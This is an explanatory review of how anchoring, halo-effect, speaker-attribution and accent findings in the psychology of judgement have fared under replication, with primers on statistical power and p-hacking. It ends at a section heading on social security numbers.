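# Anchoring, priming and incidental moods: how irrelevant influences on judgement have held up to replication

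## What the research programme claimed and how its findings are tested

Anchoring, priming, incidental mood and the halo effect are reported effects in which people's judgements shift with an incidental cue, meaning something present at the time that has no bearing on the right answer. In anchoring, a numerical estimate moves toward a number the person considered beforehand, even an arbitrary one. In semantic priming, exposure to a word or idea makes a related one quicker or easier to process. Some psychologists went further and claimed that a word, image or symbol can alter people's later conduct or attitudes without their awareness. Many call this social priming, though behavioural priming is more exact. Incidental affect is a mood or emotion whose cause has nothing to do with the judgement at hand. In the halo effect, one favourable or unfavourable impression of a person spreads to judgements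 of their unrelated traits or of what they say.

Most of the famous experiments date from the 1970s to the 2000s. Since 2011, psychologists have repeated many of them with more participants and with the analysis fixed in advance. Some effects held, some shrank and some vanished. Common sense would not have predicted which, so it helps to know what the experimenters were looking for and how far a result from a small experiment can be trusted.

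### Heuristics and biases

The field took its vocabulary from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people estimate probabilities and unknown quantities using a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts. One is representativeness, or judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a stereotype. People told about a shy, tidy man called Steve judge how likely he is to be a librarian by how much he seems like one, and neglect the fact that there are far more farmers than librarians. Another is availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who heard a list in which the women were more famous than the men wrongly thought it contained more women. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the third heuristic, anchoring, with a wheel of fortune whose random number shifted people's estimates.

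Tversky and Kahneman thought these mental shortcuts "quite useful" in general. They were interested in where the shortcuts fail, because the pattern of errors shows which one a person is using. They drew a comparison with eyesight, where people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works because distant things look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze. A bias here means a systematic departure of judgements from a stated standard, such as the true value or the rules of probability.

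Bias is hard to prove because most cues carry some information. Someone who thinks a blurry mountain is far away may be weighing the evidence sensibly. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) described a remedy, which is to hold the true value constant and vary only the cue. For example, the same mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one. The results are even easier to interpret when the cue is known to be irrelevant. Experimenters assign people to groups at random, so the groups differ in what they know only by chance. The right answer is the same for everyone and the cue carries no information about it. Any reliable gap between the groups must then come from the cue, so researchers can show bias without knowing the right answer or agreeing on how an ideal reasoner would weigh the evidence. But participants must recognise that the cue is irrelevant.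 If they suspect that the experimenter is giving them a hint, following it is no mistake, which is one good reason to generate a random number in front of them, for example by spinning a wheel.

Worthless information can also distort judgement. Tversky and Kahneman told participants that a psychologist had drawn a description at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, others that 30 were. Without a description, participants sensibly put the chance that a person drawn from the group was an engineer at 70% and 30% respectively. Then they read about "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and no children. The description was written to give no clue to his profession, but participants now put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever group they believed he came from. Later work softened the general finding, and in 1996 Kahneman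 and Tversky summarised two decades of such experiments by saying that people underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them.

The 1974 article never defined a heuristic. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) said that a person uses a heuristic when they answer an easier, related question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. One of his examples was a survey of college students. When it asked about general happiness first and then about the number of dates in the past month, the answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, as if students were reporting how they felt about their love lives. Anchoring remained part of the programme although it does not fit this definition. An anchor makes a particular answer come to mind more readily, but it does not replace the question with an easier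 one.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed much of this, arguing that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory (Gigerenzer, 1991). In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate worried about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that "probable" in ordinary English can mean plausible, and that many people reasonably read "bank teller", set beside the longer option, as "bank teller who is not a feminist". When researchers asked for frequencies instead, the error rate fell from about 85% to 20% or less. On this view, a shortcut that fails on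 a laboratory puzzle may be sensible in the settings where people normally use it. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, still maintains that many supposed biases are functional in the real world.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had never thought heuristics useless, and that they had shown in 1983 that stating the problem in frequencies reduces the Linda error. By their count, the philosophical dispute over probability affected only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article, and the pull of an arbitrary number was not one of them. Gigerenzer counted five out of thirteen. People also misjudge frequencies, so using them does not remove every error. Kahneman later argued that illusions come and go because people correct an intuitive answer when a rule they accept comes to mind in time. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, quotes him calling the evidence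 for the psychological reality of Gigerenzer's alternative, "fast and frugal" heuristics, "thin and contested".

The dispute over standards mostly does not apply to incidental cues, because no school of statistics recommends basing estimates about world affairs on a wheel of fortune. Gigerenzer's other objection is stronger. He said that the heuristics were so loosely specified that one of them could be fitted to almost any result. For example, representativeness could explain why people neglect base rates, and anchoring could explain why they rely on them too heavily. Kahneman and Tversky replied that much good psychology is like this, and that the Gestalt rules of visual grouping are valuable even though they do not predict the grouping in every display. That is a reasonable reply, but a theory that can fit any result does not help researchers recognise a fluke.

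### How moods and primes joined the programme

Research on moods, primed words and halo effects came largely from social psychology. Tversky and Kahneman had stressed that the biases they described did not stem from wishful thinking or other motives. Kahneman explained that they did this because social psychologists in the early 1970s took emotional bias for granted, whereas a purely cognitive bias was new. The "affect heuristic", in which people answer a complex question according to how they feel about its subject, took about thirty years to be recognised alongside representativeness and availability.

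Kahneman's 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* then brought these findings together in one book. Its introduction illustrates bias with a halo effect, in which an audience rates a handsome, confident speaker's remarks more highly than they deserve. Its fourth chapter is about priming and contains 29 priming effects, according to Sherman and Rivers (2021) in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*. The book made anchoring and priming look to general readers like equally solid parts of one science, although priming was the less solid of the two and Kahneman was worrying publicly about it by 2012.

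The first article Tversky and Kahneman wrote together, in 1971, was about researchers who trust small samples. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls that Tversky surveyed participants at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, and that the respondents greatly overestimated the chance that a result from a small experiment would replicate.

### What a small experiment can show

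In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, expose the groups to different cues, and compare their average judgements. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual judgements vary. If the averages differ by 8 points and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Some researchers report a correlation, r, instead. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), which is roughly half of d when effects are modest, so a d of 0.4 corresponds to an r of about 0.2.

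The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the cue had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so 5% of properly run tests of a non-existent effect will produce a significant result, which is a false positive. People often misread the p value as the probability that the finding is wrong. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible sizes for the effect, calculated by a method that captures the true size in 95% of repeated studies. A wide interval means that the study's estimate is imprecise. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect exists at a stated size; 80% is the usual target.

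Bargh, Chen and Burrows put 15 people in each group of a celebrated 1996 priming experiment. In a study of that size, chance differences between the groups make the measured d vary around the true one with a standard error of about √(2/15), or 0.37. With 30 people in all, the measured difference must be about 2.05 standard errors from zero to reach significance, which means a d of about 0.75. Every significant result from such a study therefore looks large, whatever the true effect. A measured d of exactly 0.75 has a confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.5, so the data are compatible with almost any effect in the expected direction.

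If the true effect is 0.4, a respectable size in psychology, the study succeeds only when chance adds at least another 0.35. Its power, the probability that it succeeds, is therefore just under 20%. To raise that to 80%, the researchers would need roughly 100 people per group, or nearly 400 if the true effect were 0.2.

Low power wastes effort and can also inflate published effects. Among the studies that reach significance, the average measured effect will be about 0.95, more than twice the true effect. If journals publish only those studies, a careful replicator who trusts the published estimates will calculate that 19 people per group are enough, and the replication will fail more than three times in four even though the effect is real. Low power also makes a significant finding less likely to be true. If 20 of 100 hypotheses are correct, studies with 20% power will detect 4 of them, and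 the 5% error rate will produce 4 false positives from the other 80, so half of the significant findings will be wrong. At 80% power, studies will detect 16, and the same 4 false positives will make up only a fifth of the findings.

Sherman and Rivers calculated that the 1996 priming experiment, with 15 people per condition, had 80% power only if the true effect size (d) was at least 1.06. They thought an effect that large was unlikely from such a subtle manipulation.

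A study's design matters as much as its number of participants. In a between-subjects design each person gets one version of the cue, while in a within-subjects design each person gets every version, usually over hundreds of trials, and serves as their own comparison. Sherman and Rivers took four reliable tasks, two from cognitive and two from social psychology, and analysed the data both ways, using only each person's first trial for the between-subjects version. All four effects were clear in the full data. Only one was statistically significant with first trials alone, at p = .048, and the confidence intervals were more than three times as wide. In one of the tasks, people decide whether a string of letters is a word, and do so faster after a related word. Sherman and Rivers estimated that a study of this effect needs 17 participants with a within-subjects design and 602 with a between-subjects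 design. All 29 of the priming effects in Kahneman's chapter came from between-subjects designs.

### Getting to p < .05

All of this assumes that researchers run one test and report it, which they often did not do. P-hacking means trying several analyses, or several points at which to stop collecting data, and reporting the one that reaches significance. It does not require dishonesty, because researchers have to make choices such as whether to leave out people who answered very slowly or adjust for gender. Several choices are defensible, and a researcher who hopes for a result will tend to find the one that produces it the most sensible.

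In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 sets of random data in which no effect existed, starting with 20 observations per group. They counted how often a researcher who took common liberties would still find a statistically significant result.

| Liberty taken | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes; report either one or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
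| Test at 20 per group; if nothing shows, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an interaction with it, if that helps | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions; report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Two outcomes and extra participants | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Two outcomes, extra participants and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four liberties | 60.7% | 21.5% |

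The false-positive rates climb so steeply because each liberty multiplies the number of possible tests. Two outcomes and their average, each analysed with and without gender, across several pairings of conditions and at two sample sizes, give a researcher dozens of chances to find a significant result. Repeatedly checking the data raises the rate by itself. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after every additional person per group and gives up at 50 will find a significant effect 22% of the time when none exists. In a survey of behavioural scientists that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results.

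"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment with a result that must be false, since a song cannot change a person's age. In the paper's first account, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). The paper also gives a full account, which includes 34 students, a third song left out of the first account, about a dozen other questions, and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was .33.

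The 61% is the share of non-existent effects that would come out significant if the researcher used all four liberties every time. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a post on a blog about the credibility of research, some took the figure to mean that most published psychology might be false. The simulation does not support that, because the share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true and how freely researchers really took the liberties. A later analysis on the same blog, *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), reached the milder conclusion that, with a stricter threshold for significance, readers can have some confidence in the direction of published effects, but that selection has inflated their sizes.

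### Combining and repeating studies

Publication bias arises after the data are collected, because positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. It is a particular problem for meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies of one question, because pooling inflated results gives a precise but inflated estimate. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so when journals have filtered out negative results, the smallest published studies show the largest effects. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) found this pattern in studies of incidental anchors, which are numbers that are present but that participants are not asked to compare with anything. The estimated effect for an ideally large study was close to zero.

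The same analysis also reported heterogeneity, which is variation in the true size of an effect from study to study. The usual index, I², is the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not account for, and here it was 37%. High heterogeneity can mean that an effect is real in some settings and absent in others, or that the studies differed in how much researchers' choices inflated the results. I² alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

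The more direct check is to repeat the experiment. A direct replication keeps the procedure as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. For decades social psychologists valued conceptual replications more, because an idea seems sturdier if it holds up under several procedures. Simmons and colleagues showed that this reasoning is flawed, because a new procedure brings new choices of outcome, condition and sample size, which give researchers the same flexibility again. They had presented the Beatles study as a conceptual replication of an earlier study in which a children's song made students feel older.

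In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recommended that researchers report every measure, every condition, every exclusion and their rule for stopping data collection. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, they placed special weight on preregistration, in which researchers record the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. This restores the meaning of the 5% error rate. A large, preregistered direct replication that finds nothing is therefore hard to explain away. To defend the original finding, a researcher has to propose a hidden moderator, some unrecognised feature of the setting or sample, and then show that the effect depends on it.

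## From 1920: judging a statement by who says it

The halo effect takes its name from a 1920 study of army ratings by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who found that officers' marks for quite different qualities in their men agreed suspiciously well. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of the figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the marks for intelligence correlated .64 with those for character, .58 with those for leadership and .51 with those for physique. Eight judges also rated the cadets on general ability as officers and on flying, and the average correlation between the two was .67, although flying is a specialised skill. Thorndike concluded that a judge forms an overall opinion of a man and lets it influence every mark.

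A simple model gives a sense of how much colouring that would take. It assumes that intelligence and physique are unrelated, and that each mark combines the quality itself, the judge's overall opinion and random error. If the opinion accounts for the same share of the variation in both marks, the correlation between them equals that share. A correlation of .51 would then mean that about half of the variation in the marks for physique came from the judge's general opinion of each man.

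That calculation assumes that the two qualities are unrelated, which the ratings alone cannot establish. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that people with pleasant personalities may be better looking on average. They also showed how ratings can correlate when no judgement has influenced another. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate.

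Settling the matter takes an experiment that changes only what the audience believes or feels about the speaker.

### Famous names on other people's words

Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, tried this with literature. Students ranked a set of well-known authors by literary standing, and later ranked 16 short prose passages that carried those authors' names. Robert Louis Stevenson had written all the passages, and Sherif had chosen ones of about equal quality. Students tended to rank a passage higher when it carried a name they admired, and the average correlations between the two rankings were between .30 and .53.

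Lorge and Curtiss (1936) did something similar with politics. About 100 students read 50 passages, each printed with two names, chose the real author and rated the passage. Later they rated the passages again with the right name attached. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, recount the best-known case, a sentence in which Thomas Jefferson recommends "a little rebellion, now and then". People agreed with it more when they thought it was by Jefferson than by Lenin.

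Lorge took such shifts as evidence that an author's prestige carries over to the statement. The American psychologist Solomon Asch objected in 1948 that readers may, more sensibly, be interpreting the same words differently depending on who wrote them. Rebellion suggests a healthy nuisance to government when Jefferson recommends it, and a revolution when Lenin does. A reader who approves of one and disapproves of the other has understood the sentence in two ways, and has not necessarily let a feeling about the author override the content.

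Asch tested this by giving two groups of students the same passages with different authors' names. One passage was about the power of business and labour. Students who thought the union leader Harry Bridges wrote it took it as a promise to defend what workers had won. Those who thought Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote it took it as a call for a more enlightened capitalism. Six of the 35 students in the Johnston group refused to believe that he was the author, while nobody in the other group doubted that Bridges was.

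Asch also reworked Lorge's data and found that authors' names had a fairly weak effect on ratings. Readers had rated both the authors and the passages on a five-point scale. When they rated the true author four points higher than the person they had guessed, their rating of the passage rose by just under one point on average. When they rated the true author four points lower, it fell by only 0.19. The effect also varied a great deal between passages. The American Communist leader Earl Browder's denunciation of a "parasitic capitalistic class" was so definite that its rating hardly depended on whether readers credited it to Browder or to Franklin Roosevelt. The rating of a vaguer attack on "unscrupulous money changers" changed a lot with the name. Asch's account predicts this difference, because a vague passage leaves more room for the author's name to change its meaning. But Asch picked the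 six passages in this comparison because their results were extreme, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The modern test comes from Many Labs, a project that ran the same set of computerised experiments on 36 samples of participants. Klein and colleagues attributed one quotation to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Across 6,325 people, participants agreed with it more when it was attributed to Washington (d = 0.32, 99% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.39). The effect is clearly present, but it is unknown whether it has shrunk, because Klein and colleagues could not calculate an effect size from the 1936 report.

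Significant results appeared in 47% of the samples, which is a reasonable rate given their size. The typical sample had about 100 people, or 50 per group, and a study of that size will detect a true d of 0.32 only a little more than a third of the time. No sample showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. The size of the effect varied more than chance would produce (I² was 52%), partly because it was larger in American samples.

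### When a name is evidence

None of this shows that the readers made a mistake. A speaker's identity can be real evidence, and the rules of probability specify how much. Take the odds that a claim is true before anyone asserts it. After a speaker asserts it, the odds should be multiplied by

P(speaker asserts it, if true) ÷ P(speaker asserts it, if false).

Suppose a claim starts at 50–50, and an expert would be three times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. After hearing the expert make the claim, the listener should put its probability at 75%. If the speaker was handed a script and would make the claim either way, the ratio is 1 instead of 3, and the probability should stay at 50%. A speaker's looks, accent or fame are therefore incidental only when they don't change this ratio, and a listener who ignores them when they do is making a mistake.

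By this standard Sherif's students did nothing wrong. They had no reason to suspect the names were false, great writers do write better than mediocre ones, and the passages gave them almost nothing else to go on. Asch thought some of them were not evaluating the prose. Given an impossible task by a professor, they may have tried to guess which passages the professor expected them to like. One student suspected the names were false and ranked the passages without them, and others hid the names from themselves.

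The Washington quotation fails the test for a different reason. Agreeing with a political sentiment depends partly on what the speaker meant by it, and Washington and bin Laden would have meant very different things. The larger effect in the United States fits either explanation. Americans presumably like Washington more than foreigners do, which would produce a stronger halo, but they also know more about what he stood for, which would do more to change the meaning of the words. The experiment shows that attribution changes agreement by a modest, repeatable amount, but it doesn't answer Asch's objection.

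### Warm, cold and intelligent

Two years before his dispute with Lorge, Asch studied how people form impressions of others. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), he read lists of traits to college students and asked them to imagine the person described. One group of 90 students heard *intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious*. Another group of 76 heard the same list with *cold* in place of *warm*. The students wrote a short sketch of the person and then chose the trait that fit better from each of several pairs of opposites.

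Changing that one word changed much of the impression people formed. In the warm group 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous", while most of the cold group chose "ungenerous". The warm person also seemed happier, funnier, more sociable and more popular. One student who heard "warm" imagined a scientist who persevered for the good of others, and one who heard "cold" imagined a snob whose success set them apart from ordinary people.

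Asch offered these results as evidence against the halo effect, although they closely resemble one. A halo should improve ratings of every trait, but the warm person was rated no more honest, reliable, strong or serious than the cold one. Asch thought instead that traits change one another's meaning. In a later experiment in the same article, 30 students compared a warm, witty person with a cold, witty one, and all of them said the wit was different. One wrote that the warm person laughs with the audience and the cold one laughs at somebody. Other traits could also diminish warmth. When the list included *obedient*, *weak* and *shallow*, one student took warmth to mean "a dog-like affection".

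Asch's word lists weaken his argument. Both already described the person as industrious, determined and cautious, so hardly anyone would have judged either version unreliable or frivolous, even if there was a halo effect. Asch also assigned the lists to whole classes rather than to students at random and, as was normal in 1946, reported no statistical tests.

Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also called *Forming Impressions of Personality*, repeated three of the experiments online with a preregistered plan, random assignment and 1,023 participants. They counted the positive words in each written description and subtracted the negative ones. Descriptions of the warm person averaged 3.24 and those of the cold person 1.77 (d ≈ 0.66). Replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no detectable difference, which fits Asch's claim that some traits matter more than others.

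The replication did not support the idea, which many textbooks cite Asch for, that warmth matters more than competence when people form an impression of someone. Of those who read the warm list, 55.3% ranked "intelligent" as the most important trait for their impression and only 19.5% chose "warm". Of those who read the cold list, 36.2% chose "intelligent" and 30.0% chose "cold". Nauts and colleagues pointed out that Asch's own figures had never supported the textbook claim either. In 1946 only 6 of 42 students ranked "warm" first, which is exactly the number expected by chance with seven words to choose from.

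So the effect of the word "warm" on the overall impression is reliable, but it is a poor example of bias. Someone who hears that a stranger is warm, and knows almost nothing else, has good reason to expect generosity, because "warm" and "generous" overlap in meaning.

### Good looks

Physical appearance is a better test, because a pretty face is not part of the meaning of "kind" or "clever". Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) gave each of 60 students at the University of Minnesota photographs of three people, one attractive, one average-looking and one unattractive. The students rated each person on 27 personality traits and predicted how their lives would go. They expected the attractive people to have more desirable characters, happier marriages and more prestigious jobs, but did not expect them to be better parents.

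Nisbett and Wilson thought such experiments demonstrated only a weak form of the halo effect. A photograph shows almost nothing about marriage prospects, so the students had to guess, using a general and possibly false belief that attractive people have attractive personalities. The stronger claim is that a halo changes people's judgement of something they can examine for themselves.

Landy and Sigall (1974) came closer to testing that. Sixty male students graded an essay, either good or poor, from 1 to 9. Some saw a photograph of the supposed writer, either an attractive or an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photograph.

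| Supposed author | Good essay | Poor essay |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive woman | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| No photograph | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Unattractive woman | 5.9 | 2.7 |

A reader who has the essay learns nothing more about its quality from the author's looks, so this experiment meets the condition for a real error. The design is sound, but with six combinations of essay and photograph, each figure in the table is an average from only about ten people, so the 2.5-point gap for the poor essay is only a rough estimate. Most of the effect in the table seems to have been a penalty for the unattractive author, since the attractive one did hardly better than no photograph.

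In much larger later work on faces, Batres and Shiramizu (2022) used ratings from 11 world regions and found that in every region, faces rated as more attractive were also rated as more confident, emotionally stable, intelligent, responsible, sociable and trustworthy. Each participant had rated faces on only one trait, so the agreement between traits came from different people and not from one person's rating of a face influencing their next. This shows that the stereotype is widespread, but not that attractiveness causes the other ratings, because something else in a face, such as a slight smile, could raise them all.

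Beauty filters, which smooth and reshape a face in a photograph, offer a way round that problem. *What is beautiful is still good* (2024) criticises earlier studies for using few raters and a small, uniform set of faces. In its own study, with 2,748 participants, the same individuals received higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness after a filter had beautified them. Attractiveness correlated with perceived sociability and happiness at .39, with perceived intelligence at .30 and with perceived trustworthiness at .20.

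A filter doesn't change the person in the photograph, so real differences in character cannot explain the gain. It may still change more than a face's attractiveness, for instance by making it look younger. Whether the raters were wrong to judge by looks depends on the trait. *What is beautiful is still good* cites research showing that attractiveness does not track measured intelligence, so inferring intelligence from beauty is a mistake. The answer is less clear for sociability. People who have been treated in a friendly way since childhood may well grow up more at ease with strangers, in which case the inference would have some basis.

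### A Belgian instructor, liked and disliked

Nisbett and Wilson tested the halo effect in the opposite direction, asking whether a person's manner changes how others judge his looks and accent. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. In one interview he was enthusiastic and said he enjoyed discussion with students. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students saw one version and rated how much they would like him as a teacher. They then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

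Viewers liked him much more in the warm version, rating him 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 in the cold version. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was about equally divided on his accent, and the great majority of the cold group disliked it. If the two groups were of similar size, the published test statistics imply a d of about 0.87 for appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.70 for accent.

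The instructor may have looked or sounded different in the two films, perhaps because he smiled more in one of them. Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This is some evidence against a difference, but 17 students per group are too few to exclude a moderate one. The silent films also couldn't show whether his accent differed, and the accent ratings are the result people quote most often. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that he might have spoken with a milder accent in the warm role.

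The students had to say how they thought they would *feel* about each characteristic if they took a course from him. A person who expects to find an unpleasant teacher's accent grating may be right, so the ratings could shift without anyone mishearing the accent. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of distorted perception than it first appears.

The experimenters also asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the instructor had influenced their ratings of his characteristics, and most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether his characteristics had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They had it backwards, or had at least missed the main cause, because students were randomly assigned to films that differed in what he said, and the ratings of everything else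 changed with it. When the experimenters pressed the students afterwards, some heatedly denied that their liking had influenced their ratings.

### Accents and trivia

Belief in a factual statement, unlike irritation at an accent, can be right or wrong. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) asked people to judge whether trivia statements were true, such as the claim that a giraffe can go longer without water than a camel. Some of the speakers were native English speakers, and others had mild or heavy foreign accents. The researchers told the listeners that the speakers were only reading out statements that the experimenters had written. This is the scripted case from the probability rule above, so the speaker's knowledge is irrelevant, the ratio is 1 for every speaker, and any effect of accent is an error.

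Listeners believed the accented speakers slightly less. On a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true", the average mark was 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar argued that accented speech is harder to follow and that listeners mistake the difficulty for a reason to doubt the statement. In a second experiment they warned listeners about this, and the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

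Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Souza and Markman (2013) found no effect of accent on belief in several similar experiments, and Stocker (2017) found none among Swiss listeners. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) found that listeners believed non-native speakers less, and that the gap narrowed when people had listened to the accent beforehand, as the effort explanation would predict. This is the main successful replication, and Lev-Ari was also one of the two researchers behind the original finding. The original gap was only about half a centimetre on a 14-centimetre line. The accent effect is therefore among the least certain effects of a speaker's characteristics on belief, even though the studies of it have the cleanest design.

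## 1974 to 2006: estimates pulled toward irrelevant numbers

Arbitrary numbers seemed to shift judgements far more than a speaker's accent did. In the experiment that made anchoring famous, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 while the participants watched. Participants said whether the right answer was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate. Kahneman later explained that he and Tversky had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. The median estimate of the African share was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

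The design is clean because the number appeared to come from a game of chance. But in their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman did not say how many people took part or how much their answers varied, so nobody can calculate d from it. They also wrote, without giving figures, that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

They also gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of numbers on a blackboard. One group saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and the other saw the same numbers in reverse. The median guess was 512 for the rising sequence and 2,250 for the falling one. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but not far enough. The first four numbers multiply to 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one. A partial product is a reasonable starting point, so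 this experiment involves no irrelevant number.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors in experiments that had not varied a starting number. In one, by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start from 90% and do not adjust down far enough, and the same error makes planners too confident about projects in which every step has to succeed. That is plausible, but they inferred the anchor from the answers, so Gigerenzer's complaint that heuristics can be fitted to almost any result has some merit here.

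### The standard method

Most later experiments copied the wheel study's pair of questions. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A separate group answers the questions without any anchor, which shows what people would guess on their own.
2. The researchers choose a high and a low anchor from the spread of those guesses, typically one standard deviation above and below the average.
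3. They tell new participants that a random device chose the numbers, so that nobody takes them for a hint.
4. Participants answer a comparison question, such as whether the average winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17°C.
5. Participants give their own estimate.

The fourth step makes people consider the number in relation to the thing they are estimating. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) showed how much this can matter in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, by asking Americans online to estimate an elephant's weight in tons and then a giraffe's in pounds. Guesses for the giraffe averaged 1,065 pounds, close to the 1,131-pound average among people who had not been asked about an elephant. When participants also had to say which animal was heavier, the average rose to 1,588 pounds. The extra question made little difference when they had estimated the elephant's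 weight in pounds.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the first group's guesses, and proposed a measure of the size of the effect, now known as the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the two groups gave the same median estimate, and an index of 1 means their medians were as far apart as the anchors, as would happen if everyone repeated the number they had been given.

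One of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions was about the length of the Mississippi. People who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles. The median was 300 miles after a comparison with 70 miles, and 1,500 after a comparison with 2,000. The anchoring index is the difference between those two medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or 0.62. Compared with the group that saw no anchor, the low anchor moved the median 68% of the way from 800 to 70, and the high anchor moved it 58% of the way from 800 to 2,000.

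The index depends on how extreme the anchors are. The psychologist Scott Plous recounts in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* that George Quattrone and colleagues (1984) asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether a college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. These absurd anchors worked as well as plausible ones, but beyond a certain point a more extreme anchor had no further effect. Past that point, raising the anchor increases the index's denominator but not its numerator, so the index falls toward zero even though the anchor still influences people. A low index can therefore mean either that people resisted the anchor or that the anchor was too extreme.

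### Estate agents

Few people know what share of UN members are African, so the early experiments left open whether anchors would affect people who knew their subject. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) tested this with estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. According to Plous, dozens of agents spent twenty minutes looking round one of two houses, with a ten-page packet of the information they would normally use. The packets differed only in the listing price, which was up to 12% above or below the official appraisal.

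One of the houses had an official appraisal of $135,000. Agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued it at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Their recommended selling prices and lowest acceptable offers shifted in the same direction. Agents who saw $129,900 and $139,900 gave average valuations of $126,772 and $125,041, so most of the shift came between the two lowest listing prices. With so few agents at each price, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

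A listing price is relevant to a house's value because it normally reflects what the owner and the owner's agent think the house is worth, so a careful valuer might well give it some weight. The agents who saw the highest price even came closest to the official appraisal. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations. Some may have been unwilling to admit that they relied on it, but others probably did not know they had. The experiment shows that experts can be influenced by a number they do not think they are using, but it is poor evidence that a worthless number can mislead them.

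### Social security numbers

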